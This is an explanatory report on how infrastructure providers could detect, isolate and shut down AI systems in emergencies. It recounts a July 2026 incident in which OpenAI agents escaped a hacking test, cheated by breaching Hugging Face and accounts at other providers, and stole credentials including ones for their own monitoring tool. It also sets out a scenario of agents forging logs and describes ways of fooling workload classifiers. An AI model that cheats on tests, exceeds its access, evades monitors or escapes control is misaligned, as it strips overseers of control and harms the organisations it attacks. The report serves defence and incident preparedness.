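# Private infrastructure providers as first responders in AI emergencies

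## Which companies can cut off an AI system

An infrastructure provider is a firm that supplies the computing, hosting, network, domain-name or chip services on which other people run their systems. Few AI systems work without several of these firms. A company that sells an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself) may rent its computers from a cloud company, pass its web traffic through a second firm and buy its web address from a third. An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing serious harm, or is about to, and someone must stop it within hours or days. One of these firms may be able to act before any official can.

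Some AI emergencies begin when a person misuses a system that works as intended, and others begin with loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, define loss of control as situations in which human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. RAND's definition suits infrastructure providers better, since they can contribute most while control is still easy to regain. The term also has some legal weight. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*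 (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the texts that use it.

Somani and colleagues found little preparation for such an event. Detection depends on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Companies' safety frameworks do not clearly define when an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. The recommendations include regular exercises and escalation procedures at AI developers, fast and flexible containment measures, and better tracking of computing resources. Most of this work would fall to developers and governments. A later RAND report, *Looking Beyond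 the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), extends the recommendations to cloud and infrastructure providers, which could keep their own AI risk functions and formal escalation routes.

### From the chip to the domain name

The lowest layer is the accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models. Its maker has little control over it after the sale, and for now control lies with whoever physically holds it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA denies that its chips contain any remote off switch. The company also opposes adding one, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would use it too. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA has since developed optional software that shows which country a chip is operating in. A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would go much further. Axios'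 *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the proposed chip as one that runs only with a valid license, so withholding the license would cut off the AI system's computing power.

The company that can cut off an AI system is often a data center operator. Some operators are cloud companies that own the machines inside. Others are colocation firms, which rent space, power and network connections to tenants with their own equipment. An operator can shut down a whole facility, which stops the AI system along with everything else in the building. A colocation firm may be able to cut power to one tenant's racks instead, but it usually can't see what the tenant's machines are doing, so someone else has to tell it which racks to shut off. Copies of the system in other buildings keep running, and there may be many such buildings. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*,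 a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

The compute provider, the firm that rents out processing power, can cut off an AI system most precisely. It controls the software that divides its hardware among customers, so it can act on one account, one virtual machine or one password. It can isolate a workload (the programs, virtual machines and containers that a customer runs) by cutting it off from networks and other systems while preserving it for investigators. It can also suspend the customer's service, which is temporary and reversible. On a serverless platform, the customer uploads only code and the provider chooses the machine that runs it, which gives the provider similar control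 over a single program.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes the text of one very narrow cutoff, a policy it can attach to a user whose credentials have leaked. The policy denies a long list of actions, including launching virtual machines, calling the AI models that AWS hosts, and creating new users and access keys. It is designed to leave existing resources alone, so a machine that an intruder has already started keeps running, as does any agent on it, although the agent can no longer use the stolen credential to start more machines.

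A content delivery network keeps copies of a website close to its visitors and filters traffic on its way to the site's own server. According to *Our approach to abuse*, Cloudflare, which operates one such network, cannot remove material that it does not host. When it receives a complaint about a site that only passes through its network, it generally forwards the complaint to the site's operator and hosting company and tells the host which server is involved. It could also withdraw its service, but the server would stay up and its owner could connect it to the internet some other way. Cloudflare can disable material on its hosting products, such as its serverless platform Workers, for reasons that include active malware and the use of its platform to control malware. Cloudflare notes that even then, the material stays offline only until someone publishes it elsewhere.

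The last layer is the domain name. A registrar sells names to customers, and a registry runs the master database for an ending such as .com. Either can suspend a name, the registry directly and the registrar by setting a status called clientHold. Afnic, the registry for .fr, explains this status as a request to stop publishing the name in the domain name system, the directory that translates names into numerical addresses. According to *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021), a guide to registries' options, suspension disrupts access to the site and disables its email, but the content may remain on the server, where anyone with the numerical address can still reach it. ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression group, compares suspension to damming a river to catch a few fish, because it cuts off every page under the name.

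How much the two outer layers matter depends on what the AI system is doing. A harmful service that people reach at a web address loses most of its users when the address stops working. An agent that breaks into other organizations' networks sends its requests outward and may not need a web address. The effective places to cut it off are the cloud and the data center or, if the agent is only a small program that queries a model hosted elsewhere, the company that hosts the model.

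### Whose account it is

A provider that finds something alarming in an account still has to work out whose side the account holder is on.

Sometimes the customer is a person or firm using AI to attack others. An advance warning would give them time to move the operation or delete the evidence, so it makes sense for the provider to isolate the workload first and explain afterwards. It also makes sense to suspend the rest of the account, since the customer would otherwise start again. When Colgan and colleagues distinguish misuse from loss of control, they mention that misuse has an advantage for the authorities because there is an owner they can order to stop.

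Sometimes the customer has lost control of its own system and wants help. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes one such case. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent launched five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting equipment, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated everything. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed a day later, when their card was charged $6,531.30. AWS eventually agreed to accept $1,894. The agent did not resist shutdown, and a phone call from AWS would probably have ended the incident.

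Calling the customer is less useful when the agent is working against its operator. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. For accidental cases, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people set up in advance and can quickly reset; for adversarial ones, he recommends deliberate, graduated escalation. He is writing about catastrophes, but the distinction is also useful to providers in incidents as small as a runaway cloud bill. A customer with an adversarial agent may be willing to cooperate but still be a poor source of information, because the agent may have altered the logs or may hold working credentials to the account. The provider should contact the customer outside that account and should not rely on a dashboard that shows no problems. In July 2026, OpenAI became a well-known example of an operator in trouble when its models escaped an internal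 security test.

Some harmful activity comes from the account of an innocent customer whose credentials were stolen, perhaps because it protected them poorly. InfoQ describes a three-person agency with a usual AWS bill of $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its virtual machines and spent $14,000 on AI models in a single day. AI agents can also take over accounts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* that the OpenAI models also compromised a customer's account at the cloud company Modal. Suspending such an account stops the intruder but also shuts down the victim's business. A better response is to revoke the stolen credentials, isolate whatever the intruder started and leave the rest running. The AWS quarantine policy is a good first step for this customer, but a weak response to a malicious customer or an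 escaped agent, whose existing machines are the problem.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. The DN42 operator and the three-person agency had opposite problems, but both saw a sudden jump in usage, and in both cases the alarm came from a credit card because AWS billing data can lag by 24 hours. The activity log records a new machine or a call to a model within minutes, but an entry made with a valid key looks the same whether its owner, a thief or an agent used the key. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *How do you shut down an escaped model* raises the possibility that an escaped model could lawfully rent computing power through its own company. The cloud provider's customer would then be the AI system itself, and the provider could refuse its business.

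### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an out-of-control AI on a six-rung ladder, with the most costly and least precise at the top. The last column below is inferred from their description of each rung.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | How it might fail | Open to private firms without an order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough | Yes |
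| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about | Yes |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control | Yes |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Yes, if the operator is willing |
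| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many firms must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested | No |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent reaches computers outside the US | Doubtful |

Private firms can therefore take the first four steps on the ladder by themselves. Infrastructure providers appear only on the second and fourth, and the first and third are mainly the developer's. Registrars, content delivery networks and chip makers are not on the ladder, which fits how little they can do about an agent already running on someone's hardware.

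The lower levels of control are already under some strain. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators, and see signs that agents in testing may be able to get around monitoring. In September, Hof (2026, *More agents go rogue*) reported that a researcher had traced break-ins at a government agency and other organizations to a swarm of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI.

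The white paper gives an example of how several rungs can fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. The second rung fails because the agent creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list to revoke. The third fails because the developer's license gives it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm's monitoring detects none of this because the agent supplies false logs. Colgan and colleagues point out that an adversarial system would try to cause all these failures at once, so it would be a mistake to treat the combination as bad luck.

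They deliberately chose this case of a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because they think the law would still bind there, whereas people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. They conclude that in the United States, if no firm acts voluntarily, officials who want a shutdown will realistically have to get it from a court. They regard cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best, because neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough, and on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) notes that disconnection by court order could also take so long that the agent copies itself somewhere else first.

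Colgan and colleagues note in a footnote that their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines, and that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. If an agent can move faster than people can find it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. Likewise, a cloud suspension can work only if the total time needed to notice the agent, decide to act and cut it off is shorter than the time the agent needs to establish itself elsewhere.

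A firm that acts voluntarily does not have to wait for a judge, which is the strongest practical reason to look to private firms first. Voluntary action does not shorten the time it takes to notice the problem, which is several weeks in the white paper's example. A firm can decide quickly if it sets a default beforehand. Axios reported that OpenAI's responders to a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A cloud company could adopt the same rule, but it would have less information, because OpenAI's monitor reads the model's written reasoning, which a firm that only rents out the machines does not ordinarily see.

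Even a timely cutoff may stop only part of the trouble. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, which may by then involve several systems and organizations. Gruetzemacher adds that an adversarial system may leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when the restrictions end. He would keep containment in place until the threat is eliminated, which for a provider means continuing the suspension well after the visible harm stops.

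## What providers saw and did in the July 2026 OpenAI intrusion

The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. To cheat on it, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Along the way, they took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1. All three are infrastructure providers, and part of the agents' activity took place on each company's systems.

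### Ten days to an alert

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to extracts from its timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The table combines that timeline with OpenAI's. All times are UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents under test; on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
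| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline and revokes the agents' credentials; it resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 9, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered |
| July 9, morning | Agents take control of the application at Modal |
| July 9, 18:59 | Agents start storing files in the Organization 1 account |
| July 11, 04:38 | Hugging Face's production systems first return internal data to the agents |
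| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

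The July 19 alert came ten days and nine and a half hours after the first recovered action and almost six days after the last, so OpenAI had no part in stopping the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took another five and a half hours to start shutting down the tests. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Attributing the attack took 11 days from the first action and four from Hugging Face's disclosure.

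Hugging Face was quicker, but its systems had been leaking internal data for more than 57 hours by the last recovered action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. It cut off access on the Monday, so most of the delay was probably in detecting the intrusion. Several of its security tools had produced warnings, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but nobody had connected them or treated them as severe enough. The busiest day was a Saturday, with 7,677 recovered actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

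The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face cut it off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 700 agents took part. They found that many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. They don't know why the runs ended. The number of recovered actions fell by half that day. The agents' transcripts confirm that the remaining agents lost access to Hugging Face on July 13.

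Hugging Face had protected its own systems but could do nothing more from its position, and the agents kept running for six more days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they spent July 13 to 19 attacking OpenAI's internal networks.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face had the most evidence because it was both the victim and one of the agents' hosts. The agents used the leaked credentials of real users and passed instructions and results to each other through public datasets on the site, which from the outside looked like customers publishing data. The signs were clearer inside the company's network. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that access controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, although the agents still reached one object that held 136 keys. The number of attempts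 made the pattern harder to spot. The company explains, in extracts collected in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that most actions failed and that the successful ones were hidden among thousands of failures.

Modal's part was smaller. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, says in Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026) that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform or its isolation. Modal says a customer had published an address where anyone on the internet could run code in that customer's sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). OpenAI gives the same account, as do Wijk and colleagues. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also corrected its timeline to clear Modal.

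Modal's defense is convincing but limited, because a provider with a secure platform can still be hosting an attack. Hugging Face describes the customer's sandbox as the agents' base for the entire campaign. It says they ran their first command there with full administrator rights at 04:01 on July 9, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. By either account, the agents had use of the sandbox for about four days.

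It is less clear that Modal should have noticed. The application existed to run code that other people submitted, so unfamiliar code was normal. The outgoing traffic was more unusual, because the agents used the sandbox to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, to send results through public text-sharing sites and, late on July 12, to join Hugging Face's private network. A cloud company that monitors its customers' outgoing connections might have caught some of this, but without such monitoring, which a company might avoid to protect customers' privacy, it would have had little reason to look.

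Organization 1 runs a platform for storing software packages and similar files. At 18:14 on July 9 the agents found one user's leaked credentials in a public archive, and 45 minutes later they were uploading files. Until July 13 they used the account to store attack tools, stolen credentials and data from other services. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of this account. Organization 1 would have seen a user log in with valid credentials and upload files, which is what its users normally do. It could perhaps have scanned the files, some of which were publicly accessible. The files could have been removed at any time, but OpenAI began preserving and removing them only after the July 19 alert.

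In late July OpenAI said that its agents had broken into four accounts at four services. Its August report covers Hugging Face, Modal and Organization 1 in detail. Even if Hugging Face is one of the four, at least one other provider's experience is missing from the public record.

### How the two investigations met

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies realized only three days later that they were investigating the same agents.

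The storage account connected the two companies' investigations. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's security team traced some of the agents' files to a single account at Organization 1 and preserved its contents, which included Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts a talk OpenAI gave in August. Two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

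The two companies needed only an account name and a few stolen credentials to make this match, not access to each other's models or customer data. Providers could exchange such details early in an emergency. Sending OpenAI the account name on July 16 might not have helped much, because OpenAI had not yet found the account. The server name was a better clue, since OpenAI would have recognized it at once. If Hugging Face already had the server name by July 17, the two companies could have made the connection during their first conversation, but OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found it.

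### When the defender's own tools refused

Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI models to analyze the attack logs. It first tried leading commercial models that run on their developers' servers, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the developers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It then did in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

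This analysis affected how much Hugging Face could cut off, because it could revoke only the stolen credentials it knew about. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face had to decode the agents' messages to find the rest. The refusals probably did not delay the July 13 cutoff, because Hugging Face says they came when it started analyzing the logs, but they may have delayed some of the cleanup.

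The filters were a kind of automatic cutoff that stopped the victim. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It does not argue for removing the filters.

### Which cutoffs could have helped

OpenAI's report, the most detailed description of the incident, doesn't mention any provider suspending an account between July 9 and 13. Neither does Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure or Modal's statement to Reuters. Modal or Organization 1 may have acted without announcing it. The only cutoff by an outside company that these sources report in that period is Hugging Face's, on July 13.

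Modal had the earliest opportunity to intervene. Isolating the customer's sandbox on July 9 or 10 would have taken away the agents' main base before they got into Hugging Face's production systems. It probably wouldn't have ended the attack, because the agents could also reach the internet through OpenAI's own server and several public services. Hugging Face found that they switched channels when blocked and rebuilt their tools whenever they had to start again. Deleting the sandbox instead of isolating it would have destroyed much of the evidence, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs it retrieved there.

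A suspension by Organization 1 would have achieved less, since the agents could store files in many other places and were already using public datasets on Hugging Face to do so. The suspension would still have taken stolen credentials offline sooner, and a report to the account's owner might have started an investigation before July 19.

Hugging Face probably had the best opportunity of any outside company to intervene. At 09:41 on July 10, the agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset hosted by the company. They uploaded the file that exposed its internal data 19 hours later, at 04:35 on July 11. Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for users' credentials and revoked any it found. The affected users would only have had to create new ones. The agents also tried to open their own accounts, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI has seen no sign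 that they succeeded. Without the leaked credentials, the agents might have had no account to work from, although they might have found other credentials. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run had come across six exposed Hugging Face credentials.

Only OpenAI could have stopped all the agents at once, and it had reasons to do so before July 9. It could have ended the test after the June 27 alert, or kept it closed after July 5, when its staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the activity, and the staff on call on June 27 had linked the suspicious activity to the test and still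 let it continue.

The shutdown was slow even after OpenAI had decided on it. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down, and on July 25 it ended training and use of the model itself. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still running.

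## How a cloud provider finds and isolates one customer's workload

Even OpenAI was slow to find every running version of its own models in July 2026. A cloud provider starts at a further disadvantage because it didn't write the software it is looking for, has many customers, and often hears about a problem from a stranger.

### From a complaint to an account

A typical complaint comes from a victim whose logs show an attack from one of the provider's IP addresses. The provider can look up which customer held the address, but it needs the exact time of the attack, because clouds reuse addresses and a different customer may hold this one an hour later. Several machines may also send traffic through the same address. On some serverless platforms, those machines run code for unrelated customers, so the provider has to search its own traffic logs to find which customer's code sent the attack.

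A credential is a better lead because an access key normally belongs to one user in one account, and the activity log records what that user did with it. But the lookup identifies the account the agent is using, which may belong to a victim.

The provider then has to find everything else under the account. The machine in the complaint may be one of twenty, spread over several regions, and a scheduled job may replace it as soon as it stops. Large companies often split their cloud use into dozens of linked accounts, so the search has to cover those too. Billing data is a good place to start. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how compute providers could help to regulate AI, notes that clouds can bill for machines by the second and that customers can hardly falsify these records. Customers may see their charges late, but the provider needs a current record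 of who has which machine to run the service. User accounts, keys and permissions usually cost nothing and don't appear on a bill, so the provider has to check them separately. Otherwise, an agent that has created an extra key for itself could use it to regain access after the provider has removed everything on the bill.

### What the provider can see

A provider can learn a lot about a customer without opening their files. Heim and colleagues list names, billing addresses, card details, network addresses and device identifiers among the information providers collect. Customers can fake much of this, but the hardware they rented and their hours of use are much harder to fake. Providers also record power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running reliably, and some record how heavily each accelerator is used. They do not normally inspect code, training data or model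 settings.

A provider might therefore know that a customer rented 64 accelerators on Tuesday, kept them busy all night and sent a large amount of data abroad, but not which model was running or what instructions it had. So Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but they considered it impossible in 2024 to cut off a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. A cloud company can easily stop one account on request, but would find it much harder to stop every copy of one model.

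Encryption hides most of the other information about a workload from the provider. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can all encrypt stored data and let customers hold the keys. A program ordinarily needs readable data in memory while it runs, so a provider that controls the machine could read it. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a protected part of the hardware that even the cloud's operator cannot read. In AWS's version, staff can do maintenance only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

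Neither technique hides who pays for the machine, how long it has run, how much power it uses or where it sends its traffic. The provider can still switch the machine off, but it can no longer check its suspicions first or make a readable copy of the memory afterwards. A confidential machine running an escaped agent might look much like one processing hospital records. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware will eventually let customers prove selected facts about their workloads without revealing anything else.

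A provider's own business records can contain evidence of how a customer uses its services, as Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit shows. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. He said that Microsoft had reviewed its own financial records, internal documents and messages, not the customer's content. The review found evidence of storage use in the Netherlands and of the use of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

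The records could show how much storage the unit used and where, but journalists with inside sources had to find out what was stored there. Microsoft cut off the unit's services while continuing its other business with the Israeli military, but it did so seven weeks after the first report. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data within days of that report. That pace may be acceptable for enforcing a contract, but an AI emergency would be over or far worse by then.

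### Telling AI training from other work

Several research groups have tried to infer what a chip is doing from signals such as power use. Most focus on whether it is training a model or doing something else, such as inference (running a finished model), because many proposed AI rules apply to training. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

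*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) comes closest to a cloud provider's situation. One evader they consider is a cloud tenant, who controls the software on a rented machine but not the underlying system. They took nine basic readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of data were almost as good as thirty. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They expect a provider to set a higher threshold to spare its legitimate customers, which would also let more hidden training through.

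They then tried to fool the classifier. It averaged 95.2% against most kinds of disguise that were new to it, but only 43–87% against evaders who had studied its inner workings. One of these evaders ran a private copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability that training was under way. Hiding training across several chips was much harder, because the chips have to exchange data in recognizable patterns, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of those attempts.

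All of this depends on readings the provider can trust. A tenant with full control of a physical server might be able to forge them, and a colocation firm may have none. A sensor outside the server avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Their classifier caught three of four ways of disguising training at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the short dip in power during each update. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

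*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different method, which needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the current a chip drew while running the work its operator had declared, then flagged any current that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it is easy to sabotage. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all hidden training of one type without showing any fault. The test also used one chip and a small model. A cloud provider would need clean recordings for thousands of customers, many of whom change what they run from week to week.

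A power meter for a whole building would be simpler to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the power fluctuations that a large training run produces roughly once a second. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, their power data was simulated, and other equipment whose power use fluctuates at a similar rate would also trigger the alarm.

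These results are impressive but matter less in an emergency. An escaped agent needs inference, which many law-abiding customers also run, and none of these classifiers separates a model writing attack code from one writing emails. A small agent that sends its questions to a model hosted elsewhere may not use an accelerator at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. The signals are most useful when they contradict what the provider knows about a customer, for instance when an account that has only ever hosted a shop's website starts running a large model overnight. Even then, the provider would probably learn more about the danger from where the account's network traffic goes than from its power use.

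### Choosing what to cut

Once a provider has found the workload, it has four main ways to act. The speeds below are estimates based on how these controls generally work.

| Cut | Speed | Precision | Side effects and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to minutes, but temporary credentials already issued may work until they expire | One key or user | Running machines continue; the customer's own programs fail if they use the same key |
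| Block outbound traffic | Seconds to minutes, but some firewalls leave open connections alone | One machine or network | Stops attacks on others and copying to other sites; the agent can still delete local files |
| Pause machines | Seconds to minutes, longer if the machine has a lot of memory to save | One machine | Stops everything on the machine, including legitimate work; some clouds cannot pause machines with accelerators |
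| Suspend the account | Quick to order, slower to reach every resource | Everything the customer runs | Stops innocent services and may lock the customer out of logs that investigators need |

When an agent is attacking other organizations, it makes sense for the provider to block outbound traffic first. Otherwise the agent could copy its model out quickly. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send a 100-gigabyte model (100 billion parameters at one byte each) in 80 seconds. An agent that only has to move a short program and a stolen key needs far less time. The provider should then revoke the agent's credentials so that it can't start new machines, and pause the existing ones before it can erase anything. Suspending the whole account is a sensible first step only if the customer is malicious or the provider can't tell which resources the agent controls.

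Switching a machine off wipes its memory, which may hold evidence such as the agent's instructions, the passwords it stole and the keys to an encrypted disk. A provider that can pause the machine should save the memory first, then copy the disk, and keep both copies outside the customer's account along with the activity and traffic logs. An encrypted disk is worth copying even if nobody can read it yet, because the customer may later hand over the key.

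AI developers can stop their own models faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before answering the next request. The delay occurs because the system caches earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the model stops answering until Control Room is working again.

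A cloud company would struggle to copy this. Its customers run their own models, so there is no single point where every request must be approved. It could require machines to check in with a central system and stop if they can't, but a failure of that system would then shut down hospitals' and banks' systems along with the suspect agent. OpenAI can accept that risk because an outage would interrupt only its own research. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before a person or an automatic monitor decides to act, which was the larger problem in July.

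### Copies, resellers and stolen accounts

Isolating the known machines is not enough if the agent has already copied itself. The provider can review what data left the account before the machines were isolated, how much left and where it went. Heim and colleagues note that clouds already meter such transfers. The provider can also search for other accounts with the same payment card, device or login address. It could look for exact copies of the agent's files by comparing digital fingerprints, but encrypting a file or changing a single character in it defeats this method.

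Resellers make the search harder because they rent capacity from a large cloud provider and resell it under their own names, so only the reseller knows who the end customer is. The provider can still isolate the right machines if each end customer has separate ones, but if customers share machines, it has to ask the reseller for help or cut off all the customers on them. The reseller's staff may be asleep, badly organized or complicit. Modal was in a similar position in July 2026, when the agents were working inside a customer's application.

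The records for a stolen account are complete but describe its owner rather than the thief. Lu lists several other ways around identity checks, including using forged or stolen documents, setting up shell companies and buying verified accounts. Know-your-customer rules would make some of these methods more expensive, but they would do little to stop a thief from taking over the account of a real, verified business.

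Spreading work over several clouds also defeats the mapping, because each provider sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues are not very worried about this for large training runs. They argue that a developer trying to stay under a well-chosen reporting threshold would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much computing power. The argument doesn't apply to an escaped model, which needs far fewer machines. Two ordinary accounts at two clouds might be enough, and the second provider would have no reason to look until the first one called. Heim and colleagues propose a secure channel for providers to exchange such information, but warn that sharing customer details raises commercial and antitrust problems. Providers would need to share much less in a single emergency, as the match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations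 showed.

### When monitoring becomes a government search

In the United States, a provider that inspects a customer's workload may also have to consider the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies acting on their own behalf. Lu examines when a cloud company that monitors its customers becomes an agent of the government.

Courts use different tests to decide whether a company that conducts a search is acting as a government agent. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with officials. The closest precedents involve scanning for images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller*,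 an appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent, because the law required it to report any such images it found but did not require it to look for them. In *United States v. Bebris*, another court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had its own business purpose.

Lu concludes that cloud companies are probably safe while they act on known violations of their own rules. A law ordering them to search customers' training data or models would be riskier, because the leading providers are not publicly known to do this already and would struggle to claim they had started for business reasons. A provider that wants to monitor for dangerous agents therefore has a legal reason to begin before any government asks.

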